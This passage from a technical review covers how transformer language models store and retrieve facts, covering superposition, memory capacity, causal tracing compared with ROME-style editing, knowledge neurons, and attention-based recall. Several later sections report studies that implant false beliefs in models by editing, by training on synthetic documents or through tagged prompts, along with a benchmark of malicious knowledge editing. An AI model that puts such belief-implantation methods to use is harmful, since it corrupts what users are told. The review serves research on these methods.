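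Single neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, with each feature as a direction that runs across many neurons. Researchers call this superposition. It is possible because a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. As Beckmann points out, a matrix can still store associations under superposition. It maps any input direction to some output, so the associations hold between directions instead of between neurons.

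Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to separate the superposed features, though Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still debate whether these recover the features a model actually uses. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the older approach, which treats the neurons themselves as the units, is almost as easy to interpret.

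### How many facts fit

Superposition also explains how a matrix can hold more facts than it has rows. Suppose a $d \times d$ matrix stores $N$ pairs of random vectors of length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. When a model looks up one key, the right answer gets a score of about 1. Each of the other stored pairs adds a random amount of about $1/\sqrt{d} \times 1/\sqrt{d} = 1/d$ to the score of a wrong answer. Because these amounts vary in sign, $N$ of them add up to only about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which stays small as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$.

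Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved a precise version of this result. Up to logarithmic factors, the matrix can store about $d^2$ associations, one for each weight, provided that every key has a different answer. With strictly perpendicular keys, it could store only $d$. For $d$ = 1,000, the capacity rises from a thousand facts to something approaching a million. The matrix can store more because it only has to score the right answer higher than every other token, not reproduce its value exactly.

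A fact can meet the formal definition of being stored and still not be recalled, because recall also depends on how far the right answer outscores its rivals. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a fact's margin as the right answer's lead over a rival. They split it into a signal, which comes from the fact itself, and cross-talk, which comes from all the other facts. When they inserted an MLP full of facts into a small transformer, recall remained unreliable until the smallest margin was clearly above zero. Attention delivers noisy versions of the keys, and the noise overwhelms a small margin.

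Garcia and colleagues also show that any MLP can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory of its own inputs and outputs, once a covariance term much like the one in ROME corrects for overlaps. The proof assumes nothing about training, so the result holds even for most MLPs with random weights. Being able to describe a layer as a memory is therefore weak evidence that it has learned any facts. But their work is evidence against the idea that each neuron stores one fact, because that would waste capacity and trained language models store facts at close to the best possible rate.

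The best-known measurement of that rate comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on artificial facts. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports their estimate that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per weight, or 1 bit if each fact appears only 100 times in training. Rounding the weights to 4-bit numbers cuts the capacity to about 0.7 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a higher estimate of 3.6 bits per weight and calculates that a founding year from the past five centuries contains about 9 bits. At 2 bits per weight, that year would take up the capacity of four or five weights, though the theory gives no reason to expect it to be in any particular four or five.

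Li also tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on obscure facts that a model could not work out by reasoning. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation between models. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted knowledge better than the number used for each token. This would be expected if facts take up room in the weights even when the model isn't using them.

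In the one-layer transformer that Nichani and colleagues analysed, either the attention weights or the MLP weights can hold all the facts, as long as there are enough of those weights. Knowing how weights can store facts therefore doesn't settle where the facts are. This also makes it less surprising that tracing points to different components in different models.

### Facts in the arrangement of the vectors

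In all these models of memory, the vectors for entities are arbitrary labels, and the facts are stored in a matrix that connects them. A network could instead arrange the vectors so that they express the facts. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric memory in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025).

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on a network of points in which many separate paths lead outward from one centre. The models memorised which points are neighbours and saw the full path to some of the endpoints. They then had to produce the paths to other endpoints, starting from the centre. A model that could only look up neighbours would have to trace the whole path back from the endpoint, one link at a time, to choose the right first step. That should be extremely hard to learn, yet the models succeeded even on very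 large networks. Their vectors for the points had come to reflect how far apart two points were, even if the two had never appeared together in training. The researchers can't fully explain why this happens, since it occurs even when the arrangement is no more compact than a table of neighbours. They expect this arrangement to make retrieval less exact and single facts harder to change, but so far the evidence comes from artificial tasks.

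Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, 2026) found something similar for facts made up of an entity, a relation and an attribute. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 entities with up to 16 random attributes each. Each entity's vector became a sum of its attributes, and the MLP layer learned to select the one matching the relation. To test this, they froze the MLP layer and wrote newly invented facts into the entity vectors alone. The frozen layer retrieved many of the new facts without further training.

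In such a network, the MLP layer is necessary for every answer but contains none of the facts. Hochman and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility for the layers they identified. The facts can be located to some extent, because everything about an entity is in that entity's own vector, but the attributes overlap within the vector. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too small, about 80% of the errors were a different attribute of the same entity, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

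Large language models can't work in quite this way. The initial vector for "Needle" is the same in a sentence about sewing, so later layers have to supply the tower's city. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a similar arrangement may form in the middle layers. In five language models, they could often use a linear map to read an entity's attributes from the vector at the last token of its name. This was most accurate between half and four fifths of the way through the network. The result shows that the information is present in a linearly readable form, but not that the models use it as the small transformer did.

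The small transformer also shows how much a lookup depends on what reaches the MLP layer. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built an MLP that stores each fact as three parts and returns any one of them when given the other two. They kept the MLP fixed and trained only the attention to handle prompts like "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", in which the model has to infer the relation. Eight training examples were often enough for high accuracy. The MLP held every fact from the start, so the attention only had to learn to give it the right input.

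### Retrieving or combining?

Calling any of this "retrieval" is already an interpretation. Deep learning researchers traditionally describe networks as combining simple features into more complex ones, as when an image classifier combines edges into a circle. Beckmann argues that the same multiplication can be read as either combination or recall. With the matrix from the worked example and the cue (0.6, 0.8), one can calculate each output number from a row of the matrix, so that the first is 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1. On this reading, the row is a pattern that the layer detects in its input (feature combination). One can also scale the columns by the cue's numbers and add them: 0.6 × (1.4, −0.2) + 0.8 × (0.2, 1.4) = (1, 1). On this reading, the columns are stored contents that the input retrieves (feature recall).

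The arithmetic is the same under either reading, but one often seems more apt. In Beckmann's example, an MLP layer first combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the person, and its second matrix then recalls that he plays basketball. It would be odd to say that basketball was present in the name. Beckmann accepts that the distinction may only be a useful way of looking at networks. If so, saying "the model retrieved a stored fact" would describe the calculation without identifying a special kind of process in it.

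He also sketches a test that could make the distinction more than that. For each output feature $k$, it measures how far a single input feature dominates the weights $w_{ik}$ that lead to it:

$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

A ratio near 1 suggests recall, because one input accounts for nearly all of the result, and a ratio near 0 suggests combination. Beckmann proposes checking whether high ratios coincide with recognisable cases of retrieval, and whether the ratios in a trained model fall into two separate groups. He has not yet run either check.

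The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a feature. In the worked example, it is 0.875 for both outputs if the features are the individual neurons and output numbers. If the input features are the two keys and the output features are the two values, each key leads to exactly one value, so the ratio is 1. If the input features are the keys but the outputs are still single numbers, the ratio is 0.5, the lowest possible with two inputs. Beckmann anticipates part of this problem and says that researchers must first separate the superposed features, but the ratio can be no more reliable than the method they use to separate them.

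His own example raises a further difficulty. Thousands of people play basketball, and a model that stores this fact about each of them will have strong weights from their features to the basketball feature. With 1,000 equally strong weights, the ratio is 0.001, which the test would classify as combination even though each link is a clear case of recall. Beckmann mentions a variant that could solve this by multiplying each weight by how active its input is on a given prompt. If only Jordan's feature is active, the ratio rises to 1. But the variant then classifies what a matrix does on one prompt, so the same weights could count as recalling on one prompt and combining on another.

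## Does knowing where a fact sits tell us how to change it?

Causal tracing led Meng and colleagues to the middle MLP layers. When they rewrote a matrix in one of these layers, the model gave the new answer, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues point out that many other studies of neural networks support claims about location in the same way.

But a successful edit at one place doesn't show whether an edit elsewhere would have worked just as well, or whether edits work better where tracing effects are stronger. Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing across layers, but only in averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues made the comparison for each fact separately.

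### Tracing and editing the same facts

They took the 652 facts that they had traced in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time. They then used ROME to replace the right answer with a false one at each of nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). Their rewrite score expresses the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

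$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 gains 0.97 out of a possible 0.98, so it scores about 99%. Edits at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, averaged 99%. Edits at each of the other layers except the last averaged above 96%, even though tracing had placed many of the facts in different layers from the ones edited.

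Hase and colleagues found that facts with stronger tracing effects at layer 6 were slightly harder to rewrite there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with stronger effects at a layer should have been easier to rewrite there. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and both together for 94.8%.

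The figure for the choice of layer is less informative than it looks, because most of the variation must come from failed edits at layer 28. All the other layers scored above 96%. The failures at layer 28 are unsurprising. ROME changes what an MLP layer adds at the entity's position, and layer 28 is the last layer, so no attention remains to carry the change to the position where the model computes its answer. Nearly all the other edits succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict.

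However, tracing also added little on paraphrased prompts, where the choice of layer left more of the variation in scores unexplained. Layer choice alone accounted for only 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for a different method of localisation, which sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

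The arithmetic of associative memory suggests that ROME works in so many layers because it needs only a matrix that takes the entity's key as input and enough later layers to carry the result forward.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*) tested whether each fact has to be edited at its own layer. Using a corrected version of ROME, they edited facts at every layer of three models, then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that was best on average. In GPT-2 XL, on the facts that Hase and colleagues had used, accuracy was 100% with the best layer for each fact and 98.7% with one fixed layer. The gap was larger for a set of biographies (89% and 83%). If an edit had to be made where each fact is stored, a fixed layer should have done much worse.

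### Changing the editing problem

Perhaps the two methods give different results because they do different things. Tracing restores a true answer after noise has obscured the entity, while ROME inserts a false answer without any noise. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing problems, some closer to tracing. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model completes with "Spain". They tried each problem with ROME, with MEMIT, and with ordinary fine-tuning of either one layer or five.

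| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Largest gain in R² from adding the tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the entity | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Make it answer "Spain" although noise hides the entity | 0.032 |

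Tracing results had a modest link to editing success only in Fact Forcing, and only with fine-tuning. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned five layers, the choice of layer accounted for 63.4% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 66.6%. They attribute the link to the noised input, since changing the target answer or the direction of the edit had made little difference in the other problems. Fact Forcing has no practical use, because nobody needs a model to name a university's country when noise has made the university unrecognisable. Even for this problem, always editing an early or middle layer would work better than using the tracing results to choose one.

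The result for Fact Amplification is perhaps the most damaging to the idea that tracing finds where a fact is stored. Strengthening a fact should be easiest where the model already stores it. But when a single layer was fine-tuned, the choice of layer left about 62% of the variation in results unexplained, and tracing explained only one more percentage point.

### Wrong place, several places or an override?

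This mismatch has at least three possible explanations. Tracing may find the wrong place. A fact may be stored in several places, and editing any one of them can work. Or an edit may override a fact without changing the weights that store it.

If tracing finds the wrong place, a better method of localisation should predict which edits succeed. Locating facts by setting MLP outputs to zero did not predict this. Datta and colleagues propose choosing layers by their gradients, which measure how small changes to the weights would affect the model's output. This usually identifies better layers than tracing. But their method compares the gradients for the old and new answers, so it may find weights that are easy to edit to produce the new answer, whether or not those weights store the fact.

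If tracing predicts poorly how well edits work because facts are stored in several places, it should predict better for facts stored in only one. Hase and colleagues tested 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929, so the spread of facts over many layers can hardly be the whole explanation. However, this test relies on tracing to identify the concentrated facts. Hochman and colleagues found a second, deeper set of layers for most facts, which also suggests that a model may have more than one path to an answer.

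*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a rule's location depends on how the prompt expresses it. In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2–4, and particular instances in layers 13–15. The study treats these as separate stores and edits both. But for prompts about the Eiffel Tower, the layer with the strongest effect moved by as much as eight layers when only the wording changed, so strong effects in different layers don't necessarily indicate separate stores.

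Hase and colleagues suggest that because each layer adds to the same vector, a strong enough addition in one layer could outweigh what several others contribute. They admit that this would be surprising, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) began with 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activations best separated true from false answers. A simple intervention on these heads made the model more truthful, while intervening on random heads usually had no noticeable effect. They then optimised the intervention separately for each group of heads. Random heads now often did just as well, and both groups matched fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were each enough on their own. Truthfulness is a general tendency,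 unlike knowledge of a particular fact, but the result probably applies to editing facts too. An optimised edit can add new content, so its success is weak evidence of what was there before.

If an edit overrides a fact rather than replacing it, the model should process the new fact differently, and the old one should still be recoverable. Benz and colleagues looked at how GPT-2 XL processed one fact by converting its internal vectors into rankings of possible next words as it completed "Elon Musk was born in". A word connected with South Africa first appeared among the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first three layers later. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. If the edit had simply exchanged one birthplace for another, the answer should have appeared at about the same depth as before, but this is only one case.

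In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models go back to old facts. They edited a Llama 3 model to name Donald Trump as president, but it went back to Biden when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt. Other prefixes repeated the old answer or summarised its Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia summaries brought back the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME edits and 73% after edits with AlphaEdit, a more recent method. Both methods had scored 100% without a prefix. The researchers traced the reversal to attention heads in later layers, which brought the old answer to the final position. In earlier layers, at the entity's position, the old answer ranked below the new one.

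Xie and colleagues built the test from cases that met their definition of a superficial edit, so these percentages don't measure how often an ordinary edit fails. The prefixes also mention the old answer, so the attention heads may have partly copied "Biden" from the prompt instead of retrieving it from weights that the edit had missed. A prefix that didn't hint at the old answer would make a better test.

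Further interventions could distinguish the three readings. Before any edit, a researcher could disable the traced layers and other candidates, separately and together. If the model still recalls the fact when any one of them is disabled, but not when all are, the fact is stored in several places. If it recalls the fact without the traced layers but not without some other group, tracing has probably found the wrong place. After an edit, the researcher could remove what the edited layer adds at the entity's position. If the old answer returned, other weights must have stored it, and the edit only overrode it. No single intervention would be conclusive, because a layer can be necessary for recall without storing the fact.

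### The case against knowledge neurons

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue more radically that these methods do not find knowledge at all. They criticise both ROME and the proposal by Dai and colleagues that a handful of neurons express each fact. They applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar, using sentences in which BERT had to choose between words such as "this" and "these" before a noun. The search found the same neuron for every plural pair they tried, and another neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this". By the usual measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers.

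The plural neuron's effects did not closely match the rules of grammar. Switching it off made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but tends to appear with plural ones. Editing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical predictions. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and test set. They conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", regularities in which words go together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

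The comparison with grammar shows that the search finds neurons that make a word more likely, whatever the reason. This removes much of the support for calling them knowledge neurons. The weights may still hold facts, because a fact spread over a whole matrix could also give a few neurons an unusually large influence.

ROME changes answers far more reliably, so Niu and colleagues tested whether the changes extend to equivalent statements. After they edited GPT-2 XL to name Rome as the capital of Canada, it gave that answer when asked for Canada's capital, but still continued a sentence about Rome with "is the capital of Italy". After another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

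The failure to reverse the fact was expected, because ROME's associations run only one way. The toothache example is more revealing, because the original model linked both expressions to dentists and the edit changed only one of those links. This kind of edit changes what the model associates with a particular name more than what it associates with the thing named.

Niu and colleagues nevertheless reject Hase and colleagues' conclusion that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not help anyone change its behaviour. They think editing falls short because it targets only the MLP weights, and that an account of the whole path to the answer, including attention, might give better control.

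### What follows from an edited fact

Someone who learns that a friend studied at Harvard instead of Trinity College Dublin will also conclude that the friend lived near Boston. Yao and colleagues tested whether edited models make inferences of this kind. The models succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% on paraphrases of the edited fact.

Choosing a better layer does not solve the problem. Datta and colleagues measured performance on related questions at every layer. Even at the layer that did best on them, scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.67 across the models and test sets, while scores for the edited statement itself were mostly above 0.95.

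Where a fact is stored may not explain all of these failures. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that models also do much worse on multi-step questions when the new fact is simply given in the prompt. No weights are edited in that case, so part of the difficulty must lie in reasoning from a new fact that conflicts with what the model has learned. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that includes related facts in the edit and reports better results, but the method cannot guarantee that the edit will reach facts nobody thought to include.

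Edited models usually still recall the new fact when a prompt is simply paraphrased, but they can fail when it is negated. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models also answered "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". When the edit instead stated that her language is *not* English, the models again gave English as her language. All nine editing methods tested failed on negated prompts across four sets of facts. The models also performed considerably worse when they had to judge whether the new statement was true or false.

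They blame shortcuts, meaning that an edit may only tie "Darrieux" to "English", regardless of what the sentence says about them. The design of these models makes this likely, because the edited matrix acts at "Darrieux" and adds the same push towards "English" even when "not" follows. The later layers have to handle the negation, but the edit was optimised only to produce one word.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether models come to believe implanted facts. The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to program a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief.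 Putting the claim in the prompt worked well in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged.

The most effective method was to train the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. Models trained this way used most of the claims in related tasks and defended them in debate. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A strict test of the models' activations still distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from truths, but not the most plausible ones.

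This training requires no decision about where the fact belongs. But the methods differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that location is irrelevant. AlphaEdit accepts only short statements, so Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into single sentences, while the training documents spelled out many of the consequences. The result does at least show that a fact can be implanted deeply without first locating the one it replaces.

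A model can sometimes act on a new fact without any change to its weights for that fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a special tag. They then put new claims in the tag. On simple questions, the model acted on these claims without mentioning the tag in 86% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Its weights were the same for every new claim, so they could not have stored any of them. Under repeated challenge, the model maintained the claims less consistently than models trained on documents about the particular claim, so storing a claim in the weights may help a model maintain it when challenged.

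Editing raises further problems in models that reason at length before answering. *CRANE* (2026) reports on edits to reasoning models that also accept images. Some edits destroyed the step-by-step format of the reasoning. After others, the model reasoned about the contradiction between the new fact and what it had learned instead of accepting the new fact.

### Regions as a guide

Researchers who edit models still use causal tracing, mostly to choose a range of layers for a whole model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses it to select layers 3–10 of Gemma-2-2B and compares editing results for eight candidate ranges. *Moir* (2026) selects a separate range for each of six models and notes that instruction tuning moved the tracing peak in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14.

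They reply that Hase and colleagues refuted a claim about individual facts, and that the map averaged across facts remains useful. Hase and colleagues partly agree, and say tracing showed that the last token of the entity's name, where ROME works best, is important. Park and Jo found that edits to masked diffusion models also worked best at the last token of the name and in early to middle layers, and much less well at positions after the name. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them out.

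Comparisons between ways of choosing layers support a moderate version of this defence. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a Gemma 3 model that accepts images, editing the layers chosen by tracing worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures, though mostly by less than half a percentage point. The last three layers are also a weak comparison, because a change made there has little room to spread. Datta and colleagues found that layers chosen by tracing did better than random layers, and that layers chosen by their own gradient method usually did better still. How much the choice matters depends on the model. On one test set, accuracy in GPT-2 XL was 85% with random layers and 99% with the gradient method, but in LLaMA2-7B it was around 96% with both.

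Knowing the right region is not enough to know how to edit it. Park and Jo could insert one-token answers into diffusion models about as well as into ordinary ones, but longer answers often failed. Diffusion models fill in an answer over several steps, and the edit was optimised only for the first, when the whole answer is still blank. Optimising it for partly filled answers as well largely solved the problem, without changing the edit's location.

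A region can be a good place to edit even if the fact is stored elsewhere, because by that point the model has identified the entity but has not yet passed information about it to the final position. The same region is used for both the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, so identifying it cannot explain why the model answers "Seattle" for one and "Paris" for the other.

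## By what steps does a model get from a question to an answer?

To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", a model has to combine information about the tower with information about what the sentence requires. Knowing which layers matter for a fact doesn't explain how the model does this.

### Gathering and extracting

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) describe three steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. (Geva also led the different team that proposed the key-value reading of MLP layers.)

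1. Early MLP layers add many of the entity's attributes to the vector at the last token of its name.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the final position of the prompt.
3. Attention in higher layers extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the entity's vector and adds it at the final position.

Only attention moves information between positions, so researchers can block it between chosen positions to test which transfers an answer depends on. This method, attention knockout, differs from causal tracing, which tests which states can restore an answer. The researchers applied it to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using prompts that the models completed correctly. When the final position could not attend to the entity's tokens in a stretch of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%,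 and the effect peaked in lower layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the entity, whichever comes first in the sentence.

To see what the entity's vector contains by then, the researchers converted it into a ranking of words. They measured what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, leaving out common words. The share rose from layer to layer and reached almost 50%. Removing the output of ten adjacent early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88%, while removing the output of attention reduced it by less than 30%.

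For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The information the model gathers at a name seems more like a set of associations of mixed quality than a list of facts.

For the third step, they examined what each attention layer added at the final position. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer of GPT-2 XL added a vector whose top-ranked word was the model's answer. At least one MLP layer did so in 31.3%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the entity's own vector at that point, so attention did more than copy that vector's most prominent word.

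The attention heads that retrieve attributes may also store some of them. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one attention head already linked a token of the name to the answer.

One weakness is the choice of prompts. For GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues followed the sampling procedure that Meng and colleagues had used for their test set. Saynova and colleagues found that this test set contained many facts that the model could guess or was unlikely to have memorised. The three steps may therefore describe how the model completes factual sentences in general, including by guessing.

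### Contributions that add up

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue that extraction is less selective than the three-step account suggests. They mainly studied one model, Pythia-2.8b, using a small set of handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A transformer's final vector is the sum of its components' outputs, so the researchers could calculate how much each component directly raised the score of each possible answer. They also split each attention head's contribution into the part that came from the entity's tokens and the part that came from the relation's tokens.

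They found four sources of support for the right answer:

- Entity heads (the paper calls them "subject heads") promote attributes of the entity, whatever the relation. One of them promotes "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads promote many answers that fit the relation, such as the names of countries, whatever the entity.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers at the final position promote many answers that fit the relation, without favouring the right one.

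Most of these contributions are not enough on their own to produce the right answer, but they all support it, so it gets the highest total when the model adds them up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Space Needle" adds 2 points each to the scores of "Seattle" and "1962", and that "is in the city of" adds 2 points each to "Seattle" and "Paris". "Seattle" then has 4 points and the others have 2 each, which makes "Seattle" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as either of them. Its lead over "Paris" comes from the entity, "Space Needle", and its lead over "1962" comes from the relation, "is in the city of".

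The findings of Geva and colleagues are compatible with this. When they stopped the final position from attending to anything except the entity's tokens, the share of prompts in which attention produced the answer fell from 68.2% to 31.5%. They took this as a sign that the relation guides the extraction. But the block would also remove the points that relation heads contribute, so the answer would come out on top less often even if the relation didn't guide the extraction. Both effects may be present, since Chughtai and colleagues found that the relation sometimes influences how strongly an entity head attends to the name.

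Their method measures only a component's direct effect on the answer and misses its effects on later components. They counted a prompt as answered correctly if the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, though it usually came first. They also have preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the entity in larger models.

### Relations as nearly linear maps

For some relations, a single simple formula can stand in for everything the model does between the entity's vector and the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* with the approximation

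$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the vector at the last token of the entity's name in one of the model's layers, and $o$ is the final vector, from which the model produces its answer. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are specific to a relation, such as "plays the instrument". To estimate them, the researchers took eight example entities and calculated a matrix for each that describes how small changes in $s$ would change $o$. $W$ is the average of these matrices, and $b$ is the average of what remains of $o$ after subtracting each entity's matrix times its $s$. The constant $\beta$ scales up $W$, which alone underestimates the changes in $o$.

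The formula should then work for new entities, for example by turning the vector for Miles Davis into one that yields "trumpet". For 48% of the 47 relations, the formula gave the same answer as the model for most entities. For a company's CEO, no linear method agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could correctly name many of them. The formula also did much worse when applied to the name's initial embedding, which supports the idea that earlier layers have to add information to the vector. The researchers also used the formula in reverse to work out how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar".

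In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) examined whether the way models represent entities explains why only some relations have such a linear map. They found an equally wide range in OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% agreement for a country's capital to 7.5% for a person's father. They then measured how readily each entity's vector evokes the answer in the neutral prompt "[name] is known for". This measure uses no information about the relation, yet its correlation with the quality of the linear map was 0.74 across 28 relations. A country's vector evokes its capital, but few people are known for their fathers. The correlation was weaker in the six other models they tested, and in one of them, Qwen3 8B, a simpler measure predicted the results better.

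They also tested what each term of the formula contributes. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the formula for capitals gave 12 correct answers. When they kept its $b$ but took the term $\beta W s$ from the formula for largest cities, it still gave 12 correct capitals. With $b$ alone, it gave none. The constant $b$ seems to encode the relation and $\beta W s$ the entity, much as in the additive account. But both of their tests combined terms from closely related relations (the other test used an athlete's sport and position), so terms from very different relations might not combine as well.

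In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify the relation from what each attention head contributes just before the model produces the answer. The classifiers picked the right relation out of five up to 91% of the time, but only about 65% of the time when limited to what the heads had taken from the last token of the entity's name. Much of the signal must therefore come from other words, as the second step of the three-step account requires. With 16 relations to choose from, F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) ranged from 99% for a star's constellation to 40% for "part of". Popovič and Färber note that their analysis explains how a classifier decides, and that the model may use the information differently.

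Nearly all these studies check only the first token of an answer. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo answered "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where each person had studied. That answer often counts as correct, but it is weak evidence that the model recalls which university the person attended.

### Questions with two steps

Some questions involve two facts. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It could also have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

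In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced this example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a trained substitute made up of 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and mapped which features activated which others. The map contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

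They tested the longer route by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the features for Dallas made it name other state capitals, while suppressing those for "capital" made it continue with words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Such maps gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show what the model did with information that attention moved, but not why attention moved it.

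Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of swap on a larger scale in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the model's internal vectors that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. When they exchanged the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

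To rule out the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some "8", the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as it should if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

The same swap can also change several answers. Swapping "France" for "China" made the model answer questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. This was one of the better cases. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in this form.

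Yet Gurnee and colleagues class one-step factual recall as a task that models can do without these representations. If so, inserting "China" can change which capital the model recalls, even though the model does not need the corresponding representation of France to recall "Paris". An intervention that changes an answer therefore may not reveal the steps the model would otherwise have used.

### How many layers one answer needs

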